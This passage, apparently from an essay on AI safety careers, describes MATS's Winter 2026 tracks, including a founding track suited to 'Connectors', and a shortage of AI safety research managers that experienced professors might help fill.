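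MATS has made a little more room for other kinds of people. MATS's *Winter 2026* lists seven tracks, including one for theory and one for people who want to found organisations or build the field. The founding track may suit Connectors, since Kidd thinks successful Connectors usually end up building something of their own.

Senior scientists may also be able to move into research management. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Kidd describes a shortage of research managers, who need management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with AI safety research. A professor who has run a laboratory may already have the first two, and could start to gain the third in a three-month fellowship.
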